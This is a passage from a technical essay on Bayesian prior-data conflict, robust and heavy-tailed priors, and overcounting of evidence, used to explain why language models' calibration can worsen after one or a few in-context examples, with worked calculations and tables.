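| 4 | 2.12 | 0.03 | 59% |
| 8 | 2.45 | 0.01 | 80% |

The check is least likely to detect this conflict when there are few observations, which is also when the prior pulls the posterior mean furthest from the truth. With one observation, the usual 5% threshold misses the conflict about three times in four. The prior then has four fifths of the weight, so the posterior mean is on average still 2.4 prior standard deviations short of the truth.

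Evans and Moshonov's check measures how far out in the prior's tail the true value lies, so if that value is three prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the expected $z$ rises only to 3 even with unlimited data. A single observation may be enough to detect the conflict if it is precise. In the tap-water example, where $\kappa$ is 1/4, one reading from a supply that far out has an expected $z$ of 2.68.

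The number of yes-or-no observations limits how small $p$ can be. Under the beta prior with a mean of 0.2, one yes has a $p$ of 0.20, the smallest a single observation can give. Two yeses out of two give 0.046, and three out of three give 0.012. A failed check at one or two observations would be informative, but a passed one is little reason to rule out prior-data conflict in one-shot prompting.

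Evans and Moshonov prefer to handle a conflict by collecting more data. If that isn't possible, they suggest comparing the result with the one from a noninformative prior. If the two are close enough for practical purposes, the conflict doesn't matter. After nine yeses in ten observations, the most probable value is 0.90 under a uniform prior but 0.39 under their beta prior, so here the conflict matters a great deal. Guaranteeing that the two values differ by less than 0.05, whatever the data, would take more than 357 observations.

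### Priors with heavy tails

Statisticians can instead choose, at the outset, a prior that loses its influence when the data contradict it. The normal prior can't do this because its density falls so quickly. Moving from 3 to 6 divides the density of $N(0, 1)$ by about 730,000, so the posterior stays near the middle even if it fits the observation poorly. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails, has a density proportional to $1/(1+\theta^2)$, which falls by a factor of less than four between 3 and 6.

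If the prior is a standard Cauchy, which puts half its probability between $-1$ and 1, instead of $N(0, 1)$, and the noise is unchanged, the most probable value after an observation of 6 is 5.66, compared with 3 under the normal prior. After an observation of 20, it is 19.9, compared with 10. As the conflict grows, the pull towards the centre of the prior increases under the normal prior but shrinks towards zero under the Cauchy.

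Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi argue for such priors in clinical trials. An expert may know well where a quantity is centred and how much it varies, but know very little about the tails, which determine the result when prior and data disagree. They call conjugate priors with light tails "dogmatic", and the normal prior used here is one of these. If an expert says "about 120, give or take 10", a normal prior with those numbers gives a value as far out as 180 a one-in-500-million chance, which the expert did not claim.

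The heaviness of the noise's tails also matters. If the prior is normal and the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, the calculation for an observation of 6 is the mirror image of the one above. The most probable value is 0.34, so the observation has almost no effect. A Bayesian who thinks that wild errors are common will treat a surprising observation as one of them. Under Bayes' theorem, contradicting data therefore override the prior only when the assumptions make a badly mistaken prior more plausible than a badly mistaken observation.

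O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, reviewed the theory, from the case of one observation of one unknown to models with many unknowns. They warn that the results fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use. Gagnon (2021) studied heavy-tailed priors in regression, in theory and in numerical experiments. A theorem from this literature is unlikely to apply directly to a large language model.

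### Mixing an informative prior with a vague one

A robust mixture prior explicitly accounts for doubt about the prior information. The standard reference is *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014), which describes how a new clinical trial can use results from earlier trials and so need fewer patients. Because the new patients may differ from the earlier ones, the prior is a weighted sum of an informative part, based on the earlier trials, and a vague part, in case those trials turn out to be irrelevant.

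*Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* describes a real case, the asthma drug mepolizumab in adolescents. The informative part of the prior came from adults, in whom the drug roughly halved the rate of flare-ups. It was $N(-0.694, 0.017)$ on the log scale used in the analysis. The vague part was $N(0, 12.4)$, which is centered on no effect and allows for almost any benefit or harm. The researchers tried weights on the adult data from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05.

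Each part of the mixture updates in the ordinary way, and the weights change according to how well each part predicted the data. As Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, write it, if the informative part starts with weight $w$, its new weight is

$$\tilde w = \frac{w\, m_{\text{inf}}(y)}{w\, m_{\text{inf}}(y) + (1-w)\, m_{\text{vague}}(y)},$$

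where each $m(y)$ is the prior predictive density of the data under that part alone.

Apply this to the earlier example, with $0.9\,N(0,1) + 0.1\,N(0,100)$ as the prior. Under the informative part the prior predictive distribution is $N(0, 2)$, whose density at 6 is 0.000035. Under the vague part it is $N(0, 101)$, with a density of 0.033, nearly a thousand times higher. The new weight on the informative part is

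$$\tilde w = \frac{0.9 \times 0.000035}{0.9 \times 0.000035 + 0.1 \times 0.033} \approx 0.01.$$

The vague part alone would give a posterior of $N(5.94, 0.99)$, and the informative part alone would give $N(3, 0.5)$. Averaging them with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 gives a mean of 5.91. The variance is the average of the two variances plus a term for the distance between the two means:

$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times (5.94 - 3)^2 \approx 1.07.$$

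(With unrounded weights the sum is 1.066.) The table compares this with what other observations would have done.

| Observation | Posterior under $N(0,1)$ | Weight left on the informative part | Mean under the mixture | Variance under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $N(0, 0.5)$ | 0.98 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 2 | $N(1, 0.5)$ | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| 4 | $N(2, 0.5)$ | 0.56 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| 6 | $N(3, 0.5)$ | 0.01 | 5.91 | 1.07 |

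The posterior variance now depends on the observation. When the observation agrees with the informative part, the mixture gives almost the same answer as $N(0, 1)$ did. When they disagree, the posterior is wider, and it is widest when the conflict is moderate. If the observation is 4, both parts are still plausible and lead to different estimates. An observation of 6 practically rules out the informative part, so the posterior is narrower than at 4.

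Contradicting evidence can leave a Bayesian less sure than before. In the earlier toy model of in-context learning, the occupation task had a prior probability of 0.80. After one example of the nationality task, nationality becomes the leading guess, but with a probability of only 0.71. A second example raises that to 0.96. Probability theory can therefore require confidence to drop after the first example. The drop doesn't harm calibration if the model's assumptions are right, just as the mixture's probabilities are calibrated if one value in ten really does come from the vague part.

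### Choosing the vague part

If the vague part is too wide, the informative part keeps too much weight. Replacing $N(0, 100)$ with $N(0, 1{,}000{,}000)$ lowers the vague part's density at 6 to 0.0004, because it spreads its probability over thousands of units. The weight left on the informative part is then 0.44 instead of 0.01. Weru and colleagues identify this as a case of Lindley's paradox, in which a very diffuse alternative makes a rival hypothesis look good.

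The posterior now has two peaks, one near 3 and one near 6, with a variance of 3.0. Its mean, 4.7, lies between them, where the density is low, so reporting only the mean and an interval would hide the disagreement. Weru and colleagues treat strong double peaks as a sign that the mixture has only partly resolved the conflict.

The starting weight has the same problem. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes the weight on the vague part as the probability that old and new data conflict, which is a convenient way to ask experts for it. However, *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) argues that the weight has this meaning only once the width of the vague part is also fixed. With the very wide part, the informative part would need a starting weight of about 0.1, not 0.9, to return to its final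 weight of 0.01, so the same expert opinion requires different starting weights for different widths.

One common recommendation for the vague part is a unit-information prior, which carries only as much information as one observation. This is very weak in a trial with many patients. The worked example, however, has only one observation, with a variance of 1, so a unit-information prior centred on zero would be $N(0, 1)$. That is the same prior that caused the trouble, so adding it would offer no protection.

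Weru and colleagues found that the centre of the vague part of the prior can also severely affect errors. They add that no method of borrowing from earlier data improves every measure in every situation. A method that gains power to detect a real benefit also produces more false positives if the earlier data are too favourable.

*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) confirms that a severe enough conflict drives the weight on the vague part towards 1 and the influence of the historical data towards zero. The earlier clash of three prior standard deviations, with $\kappa = 4$, is not severe enough to do this within eight observations. If the mixture has the same proportions as before and the average of the observations falls exactly on the true value, the weight left on the informative part is 0.95 after one observation, 0.92 after two, 0.88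 after four and 0.79 after eight. The mixture reacts about as slowly as the check did, again because a few noisy observations are not very surprising under either part.

### Is it legitimate to change a prior after seeing the data?

A prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before seeing the data. A statistician who finds a conflict, widens the prior and reruns the analysis has used the data twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it. The new posterior doesn't account for that choice, so its probabilities may not be calibrated. Some Bayesians object even to checking for a conflict. In their view, a prior that honestly states someone's beliefs needs no testing, since a conflict with the data wouldn't necessarily be a reason to give it up.

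Evans and Moshonov answer that knowing about a conflict is useful even to someone who keeps the prior, especially when other people will rely on the results. They don't insist on any particular response, and they concede that adjusting a prior just to remove a conflict is hard to justify scientifically.

In their paper on prior expansions, Nott and colleagues argue that whether a prior should be revised after it conflicts with the data depends on how the conflict arose. Suppose the prior came from an earlier experiment, and the conflict leads someone to discover that a colleague misreported the earlier data. Correcting the prior is then plainly right, even though the new data prompted the correction. They also see no difference in principle between revising a prior and revising a likelihood, which statisticians do all the time. This is a fair point about consistency, but revising either one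 after looking at the results has the same flaw, because it uses the data twice.

They also describe a compromise from Evans and Jang. Before seeing any data, the analyst draws up a series of priors, each weaker and less prone to conflict than the last. If a conflict appears, the analyst moves along the series until it goes away. The data still determine where the analyst stops, but the analyst can't design a new prior to fit them.

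A robust mixture with fixed weights avoids the objection. The analyst in the worked example gave the vague part a 10% chance in advance, then updated as usual. Fúquene and colleagues make the same case for heavy-tailed priors, because updating by Bayes' theorem discards the irrelevant information without a second decision by the analyst.

Some robust mixtures lack this defence. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) includes one that sets the vague part's weight after seeing the data, using the smallest weight at which the mixture passes a conflict check at the 5% level. For an observation of 6, that weight is about 0.09, so the result is almost the same as the fixed mixture's. The two rules differ more when the conflict is milder. An observation of 2.7 just passes the check under $N(0, 1)$, so the data-driven rule adds no vague part and leaves the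 posterior variance at 0.50, while the fixed mixture raises it to 0.68.

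## Which updating errors make confidence worst at a few examples

In the measurements, calibration was often worse after one example than after none. A conflict between prior and data can leave a Bayesian confident in the wrong range of values, but that doesn't yet explain this pattern. A wrong prior has the most influence before any examples arrive, so one might expect the error to start high and fall.

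Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, sees what happens and updates by Bayes' theorem. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain in advance that, over any long series of days, the share of rainy days will approach the average forecast, as long as the choice of each day doesn't depend on that day's weather. Choosing the days with a forecast near 30% gives the usual definition of calibration. If the forecaster keeps moving to new towns, one could also choose the third day in each town, when the forecaster has only two local observations. A Bayesian therefore expects to be as well calibrated with two observations as with two hundred.

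A Bayesian can expect to be calibrated and still not be. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, pointed out that someone who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on even-numbered days is perfectly coherent. To actually be calibrated, a Bayesian needs a prior and a likelihood that match the world. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the manual for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, gives a short proof that this is sufficient. If the unknown value is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn given that value, the value is also a random draw from the posterior for those data, so a 90% posterior interval contains it 90% of the time. This holds for any amount of data, so if a Bayesian is miscalibrated after one example, the prior, the likelihood or the computation must be wrong.

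No prior is calibrated in every setting. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) describes a hypothetical case in which the real chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it, so no forecaster can be calibrated. Calibration is always relative to some population of tasks, and a benchmark is only one selection from that population.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single example may not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcomes themselves. This can't fully explain the rise in calibration error, because a Bayesian who knows that outcomes are random gives them lower probabilities and stays calibrated.

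The calculations below add one updating error at a time to the normal model. They are illustrative and not fitted to any language model. As before, the prior has mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, each observation has noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior has the same weight as $\kappa = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ observations.

### A prior that is too narrow

Suppose that the true values vary from task to task with a standard deviation of $\lambda\tau$, while the prior assumes $\tau$. After $n$ examples, the posterior mean misses the true value $\theta$ by

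$$\frac{\kappa(m-\theta) + n(\bar y-\theta)}{\kappa+n}.$$

Averaged over tasks, $(m-\theta)^2$ is $\lambda^2\tau^2$, or $\lambda^2\sigma^2/\kappa$. The average of $(\bar y - \theta)^2$ is $\sigma^2/n$. The actual squared error is therefore $\sigma^2(\kappa\lambda^2+n)/(\kappa+n)^2$, whereas the posterior variance is $\sigma^2/(\kappa+n)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{actual squared error}}{\text{claimed squared error}} = \frac{\kappa\lambda^2+n}{\kappa+n}.$$

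A calibrated Bayesian has a ratio of 1. The results below are for a prior that carries as much weight as four observations and is too narrow by a factor of two.

| Examples | Actual error relative to claimed | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.83 |

The overconfidence is worst with no examples and shrinks with each one added, so it doesn't peak at a few examples. The same holds for predictions of the next observation, where the ratio falls from 1.60 with no examples to 1.40 with one and 1.08 with eight.

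In this model, an overconfident prior produces an error that falls from the first example onward, at least when averaged over tasks. This holds even if the prior is centred in the wrong place, because the formula depends only on the average squared distance between the true values and the prior mean, whatever makes that distance large.

### One task that is unusual

Zhang and colleagues, however, plotted calibration error for each dataset separately, and a single dataset can behave differently from the average. Fix the true value at $\delta$ prior standard deviations from the prior mean and draw new examples many times. Writing $Z$ for a standard normal variable, the 95% interval contains the true value whenever

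$$\bigl|\sqrt n\, Z - \delta\sqrt\kappa\,\bigr| \le 1.96\sqrt{\kappa+n}.$$

With $\kappa = 4$, the coverage (how often the interval contains the true value) depends a great deal on $\delta$.

| Examples | Coverage at $\delta = 1.8$ | Coverage at $\delta = 2.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

At $\delta = 1.8$ there is a hump, because the first example makes the interval less reliable and further examples reverse this. With no examples, the interval extends 1.96 prior standard deviations each way, so it is certain to include the true value. The first example shortens that reach by about a tenth, to 1.75, and on average moves the centre only a fifth of the way towards the truth, leaving it 1.44 away. Noise in the example often shifts the interval far enough to miss the true value.

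If the true value is moved out to 2.1, the hump disappears because the interval without examples misses every time. The hump also depends on the measure. For the same task at $\delta = 1.8$, the ratio of actual to claimed squared error falls steadily, from 3.24 with no examples to 2.79 with one and 1.75 with eight.

A hump of this kind can occur even when the prior is right, because about one task in fourteen will still lie 1.8 or more standard deviations from the prior mean. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) shows that when the prior and a single observation have equal weight, coverage is above 95% for tasks near the prior mean and falls towards zero for tasks far from it. By the formula above, coverage is 99% at the prior mean and 41% three standard deviations away. If the prior is right, these errors balance, so coverage averaged over tasks is exactly 95%.

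*Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) describes the same problem when statisticians estimate many related groups together. Hoff warns that the outlying groups, such as counties with high household radon levels, are often the ones that matter most.

This probably doesn't explain most of the measured rises. With $\kappa = 4$, coverage is further from 95% with one example than with none only if $\delta$ is between about 1.55 and 1.96. If the prior is right, about 7% of tasks fall in that range, but LLaMA-30B's calibration error rose with the first example in six out of eight tasks.

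### Examples that count more than once

Now suppose the prior is right, but the learner treats each example as if it were $a$ independent examples. This could happen if several examples were near-copies of one another and the learner took each as fresh evidence. Statisticians sometimes do something equivalent on purpose by raising the likelihood to a power, and the result is called a power posterior. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) is mostly about powers below one, which can protect against a wrong likelihood. A power above one gives the data extra influence.

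The posterior mean becomes $(\kappa m + an\bar y)/(\kappa+an)$, with a claimed variance of $\sigma^2/(\kappa+an)$. Its actual squared error, by the same steps as before, is $\sigma^2(\kappa+a^2n)/(\kappa+an)^2$. A prediction of the next observation also has to allow for that observation's own noise, $\sigma^2$, which the learner is assumed to know. For predictions, then,

$$\frac{\text{actual variance}}{\text{claimed variance}} = \frac{1 + (\kappa+a^2n)/(\kappa+an)^2}{1 + 1/(\kappa+an)}.$$

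With $\kappa = 1$ and $a = 4$, this gives the following.

| Examples | Predicting the next observation | Estimating the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 3.91 |
| 32 | 1.02 | 3.98 |

The predictions get worse and then recover, even though this case involves no conflicting information. With no examples, the learner has nothing to overcount. After one, it gives 80% of the weight to a noisy observation that should get 50%, and is too sure of the result. After many, its estimate is so accurate that the remaining error is tiny compared with the noise in the next observation.

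The learner stays overconfident in the estimate itself, however many examples it sees. The estimate's squared error approaches four times the claimed value, and its 95% intervals end up containing the truth only 67% of the time. The learner's calibration therefore improves with more examples for predictions but not for the estimate.

Subtracting 1 from the ratio for predictions leaves

$$\frac{a(a-1)\,n}{(\kappa+an)(\kappa+an+1)},$$

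which is largest at $n = \sqrt{\kappa(\kappa+1)}/a$. In the table this is 0.35, so the first example is the worst. If the prior were worth 16 observations, the peak would come at the fourth example and the ratio there would be only 1.05. Undercounting causes underconfidence instead, and more slowly. With $\kappa = 1$ and each example counting for a quarter, the ratio is 0.93 after one example, 0.88 after four or eight, and 0.93 again after 32.

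McLatchie and colleagues confirm that predictions recover with more data. They drew 1,000 datasets from a normal distribution and tried powers from 0.01 to 100, and the choice of power soon made almost no difference to the predictions. They also proved this for a wide range of models, provided there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate. Recovery can be slow with yes-or-no data, and in some of their simulated datasets the power still mattered after 100 observations.

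A wrong likelihood can cause a hump in other ways too. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review an experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen in which about half of the data points were noise-free and sat at one fixed location, while the model assumed equal noise everywhere. The error of a Bayesian regression rose to a broad peak before it fell, and raising the likelihood to a power below one removed most of the problem. Viering and Loog also describe models of whole curves in which a wrong prior alone can produce one or more peaks. These peaks are in prediction error, not calibration error, but they suggest that the narrow prior's smooth decline may not carry over from one unknown number to thousands.

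### From numbers to labels

The normal model's predictions have a width, unlike those of a language model choosing between two labels, and this difference changes the results quite a lot. In a two-label version, the unknown number becomes an unknown proportion, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, and the examples are tosses. If the coins' true proportions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a correct Bayesian who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is calibrated at every $n$.

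One faulty learner has a prior centred on one half but with half the correct standard deviation, so the prior carries as much weight as 11 tosses instead of 2. Another has the correct prior but counts every toss four times. Both predict whichever side has come up more often, so they are equally accurate.

| Tosses | Accuracy | ECE with the narrow prior | ECE when each toss counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|
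| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Accuracy and ECE both rise at the first example, as they did in most of the LLaMA-30B measurements. The narrow prior also causes a jump here, although it caused none in the normal model. With no tosses, any prior centred on one half gives each side a probability of 0.5, which is right half the time, so an error in the prior's width affects ECE only once there is a toss to learn from. By contrast, with a lopsided prior that gives heads a probability of 0.9 and carries as much weight as ten tosses, ECE falls from 0.40 with no tosses to 0.36 with one and 0.22 with eight.

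A conflict can make the ECE of label probabilities rise or fall at the first example, and overcounting can make it rise without a conflict, so we can't tell the cause from the shape of the curve.

In the table, the learner with the narrow prior is underconfident after the first toss, and the overcounting learner is overconfident. LLaMA-30B was underconfident on film reviews after one example and overconfident on reasoning tasks, so neither fault alone easily explains both results. But some of the underconfidence on film reviews may come from probability the model gave to words other than the labels, a source of error that neither learner has.

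Even a perfect Bayesian's calibration error can rise and then fall on a single task as it sees more examples. Viering and Loog give the example of a fair coin and a uniform prior. The prediction before any tosses is 0.5, which is exactly right. One toss moves it to 2/3 for whichever side came up, so the ECE for this coin rises from 0 to 0.17. After eight tosses it is 0.11. The Bayesian is still calibrated on average over all the coins the prior describes. A language model that starts with evenly spread probabilities on a balanced test set is in a similar position.

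Counting a label several times may also be reasonable. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) note that a Gaussian model has an explicit noise parameter, but standard Bayesian classifiers use the same likelihood whether or not the labels are reliable. With 100 classes and a uniform prior, one observed label raises that label's probability to only 2/101, or about 2%. Someone who knows that the labels are almost always right should be far more confident. One way to express that confidence is to raise the likelihood to a higher power, which has the same effect as counting each label several times. Overcounting is an error in the coin example only because the coins really are as unpredictable as the likelihood assumes.

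### Measurements that could separate the causes

Label probabilities have a further limitation, which no number of examples removes. If the prior has mean $m$ and counts for $\kappa$ tosses, and each toss counts $a$ times, the probability of heads is

$$\frac{\kappa m + ak}{\kappa+an} = \frac{(\kappa/a)\,m + k}{\kappa/a+n}.$$

The right-hand side describes a learner who counts each toss once but has a prior worth only $\kappa/a$ tosses. The two learners make identical predictions for every sequence of tosses. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) discusses this sort of ambiguity in studies of people, where someone who updates too much may be neglecting the prior or reading too much into the evidence. The paper proposes asking for a whole distribution of belief about the proportion instead of a single probability. If two people both give heads a probability of 0.625, but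 one holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on eight tosses and the other as if it rested on four, their distributions will differ in width.

An experimenter could also vary the strength of the prior by telling a model about 1, 4 or 16 earlier observations, then add the same new example each time and measure its weight relative to everything else. The table compares a correct Bayesian with two faulty learners. One counts the new example four times. The other counts it once but adds an unstated prior of its own, worth four observations.

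| Earlier observations | Correct weight, new to old | New example counts four times | Unstated prior worth four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 4 : 1 | 1 : 5 |
| 4 | 1 : 4 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 8 |
| 16 | 1 : 16 | 1 : 4 | 1 : 20 |

Overcounting multiplies the weight of the new example by four in every row. An unstated prior has a large effect alongside one earlier observation but little effect alongside sixteen. The identity above means the experiment can't distinguish overcounting from discounting all stated priors to a quarter of their value. It would also help to include examples that agree with the prior, because overcounting makes a learner too sure of those as well, and conflict with the prior can't be the cause.

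Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, ran a similar experiment with people. Participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The experimenters then picked a square at random and gave a hint about its colour that was right 60% or 80% of the time. After the longer look, participants put more weight on their prior and less on the hint. Probability theory doesn't justify that difference, because the question concerned a single square. Only the average of a participant's beliefs about the proportion of black squares should have mattered, not how firmly the participant held them. A test of whether a model uses prior strength correctly therefore needs several observations of the same unknown proportion.

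Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, built such a test for language models. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a probability of 0.5, but the next toss should move the first belief far more. The researchers gave nine models a record of coin tosses, or a summary of the counts, and then added the same new tosses to each. If the model's answer changes by $A$ per unit change in the old proportion of heads and by $S$ per unit change in the new one, then $m$ new tosses reveal a weight of

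$$w = m\,\frac{A}{S}$$

tosses for the old belief. For a correct Bayesian with a uniform prior, $w$ equals the number of old tosses. Across the nine models, 64 old tosses were worth between 20 and 53 new ones when the model saw the full record, and between 9 and 151 when it saw only the counts.

Other studies disagree even about whether models usually update too much or too little. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model gave opposing advice about 2.6 times the weight it deserved, while *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model tested changed its beliefs too little. Since a model can give the same tosses such different weights in different formats, an experiment that varies the strength of the prior has to keep the wording the same, or it may measure the effect of the format instead.

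## When a few examples point to the wrong familiar task

A language model has to work out which task its examples come from. If it knows many tasks, the first few examples may fit the wrong one well, so its answers can get worse after seeing them even if it updates perfectly. This problem differs from overcounting examples or trusting a narrow prior, which lead to a mistake about one unknown number.

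### Recognising a task and learning one

A model can use solved examples in two ways. In task retrieval, the examples point to a task the model learned in pretraining, and it answers using what it learned then. In task learning, it learns a new rule from the pairs of inputs and labels.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning one by changing the labels. In one test they assigned the labels at random. The model could still recognise the task from the film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", but it couldn't learn a rule from the examples. In another test they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers or letters, so the model could only work out the task from how inputs and labels were paired.

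Researchers tested GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. When the examples had random labels, accuracy was above chance but hardly improved with larger models or more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. When arbitrary symbols replaced the ordinary labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones kept improving. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well as they did with ordinary labels.

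Retrieval therefore seems to need few examples, while learning needs more examples and a larger model. But the distinction isn't sharp. Pan and colleagues point out that a model may handle arbitrary symbols by matching them to a pattern from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of retrieval.

### Clusters of tasks

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) derives both modes from a single Bayesian calculation. In the paper's model, each pretraining sequence consists of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ from one task, which has a typical input $\mu$ and a rule $w$. Inputs scatter around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, and labels equal $wx$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_y^2$. The paper allows inputs with many dimensions, but one dimension is enough to show the idea.

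The tasks come in clusters. Cluster $m$ has prior probability $\pi_m$ and a centre $(\mu_m, w_m)$, and its tasks vary around that centre with variances $\sigma_\mu^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$. Lin and Lee study the Bayesian predictor, which has the lowest possible squared error on such data. They also trained a ten-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and found that it came close to this optimum, though less so with more clusters or dimensions.

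After $k$ examples, the posterior is a mixture of the same clusters with two changes. First, each cluster's rule shifts towards the data:

$$\tilde w_m = \frac{w_m + \delta \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i y_i}{1 + \delta \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i^2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2}.$$

This is the precision-weighted average from the tap-water example, with $1/\delta$ as the prior sample size $\kappa$. Second, the clusters' weights change, as in a robust mixture prior. When the clusters are narrow, the new weights are

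$$\tilde\pi_m \propto \pi_m \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}\frac{(x_i-\mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(y_i-w_m x_i)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right).$$

The first sum runs to $k+1$ because the unsolved question's input is also evidence about the task. The predicted label is $x_{k+1}\sum_m \tilde\pi_m \tilde w_m$.

The weights can change much faster than the rules. The weights depend exponentially on the evidence, so a few examples can move nearly all the weight to one cluster. The rules shift slowly if the clusters are narrow. In one of Lin and Lee's settings, $\sigma_w = 0.05$ and $\sigma_y = 2$, so $\kappa$ is 1,600. With few examples, the prediction therefore changes mainly through the weights, which is called task retrieval. With enough examples, task learning occurs, in which every cluster's rule ends up close to the true one and it no longer matters which cluster has the weight.

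### How the error can rise

Lin and Lee call an error that rises with the first examples and falls later "early ascent." They produce it with two clusters of equal prior probability. One has inputs around $+1$ and the rule $w = -1$, and the other has inputs around $-1$ and the rule $w = +1$. The task in the prompt has inputs around $+1$ but the rule $w = +1$, so its inputs resemble those of the first cluster, which has the wrong rule.

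With $\sigma_x = 1$, each input adds $2^2/2 = 2$, on average, to the log-odds of the wrong cluster. Each label subtracts $2^2 \times 2/(2 \times 2^2) = 1$, since $x^2$ averages 2. With $k$ examples and one unsolved question, the log-odds of the wrong cluster are about

$$2(k+1) - k = k + 2.$$

The odds in favor of the wrong rule rise from 7 to 1 with no examples to 20 to 1 with one and 55 to 1 with two, so the prediction relies on that rule more and more. In Lin and Lee's calculations, this continues up to about 32 examples, after which the shift within the clusters reduces the error.

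The log-odds of the wrong rule rise only because the predictor assumes noisy labels, so each label shifts the log-odds less than each input does. If $\sigma_y$ were 1 instead of 2, each label would subtract 4. The log-odds would then be $2 - 2k$, and every example would favour the right rule.

Lin and Lee also prove a general condition. Write $\mu^*$ and $w^*$ for the prompt's task and $\tau^2$ for the variance of its inputs. For each cluster, compute the average misfit per example,

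$$D_m = \frac{(\mu_m-\mu^*)^2}{2\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(w_m-w^*)^2(\mu^{*2}+\tau^2)}{2\sigma_y^2}.$$

In the two-cluster example, $D_m$ is 1 for the cluster with the wrong rule and 2 for the other. If the clusters are narrow enough, the one with the smallest misfit gets nearly all the weight. If using only that cluster's rule gives a larger squared error than predicting with no examples, the error must exceed its zero-shot level at some number of examples. The theorem doesn't give that number, and its proof takes the limit of many examples, so it doesn't predict a jump at the first example in particular.

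### An example with three tasks

The same thing can happen with labels instead of numbers. Suppose a prompt shows film reviews labelled "yes" or "no", and the model gives prior probability to three tasks. In the praise task, "yes" means the reviewer liked the film. In the complaint task, it means the reviewer disliked it. In the children's task, it means the film is suitable for children. The praise and complaint tasks each have a prior of 0.495. The children's task is the true one, and its prior is 0.01.

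Reviewers in the examples mostly like the family films and dislike the violent ones, so the praise task explains the labels fairly well. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each example has a fixed probability of 0.6 under the praise task, 0.1 under the complaint task and 0.9 under the children's task.

The unsolved question is an enthusiastic review of a violent thriller, and the right answer is "no". The praise task gives "no" a probability of 0.05, and the other two tasks give it 0.95. After $n$ examples, the posterior weights are proportional to $0.495 \times 0.6^n$, $0.495 \times 0.1^n$ and $0.01 \times 0.9^n$.

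| Examples | Weight on praise | Weight on complaint | Weight on children's | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With no examples, the praise and complaint tasks favor opposite answers to this question equally, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The first example nearly rules out the complaint task, which had favored the correct answer, "no", for the wrong reason. After two examples, the model answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.89, and its Brier score on this question has worsened from 0.25 to 0.79.

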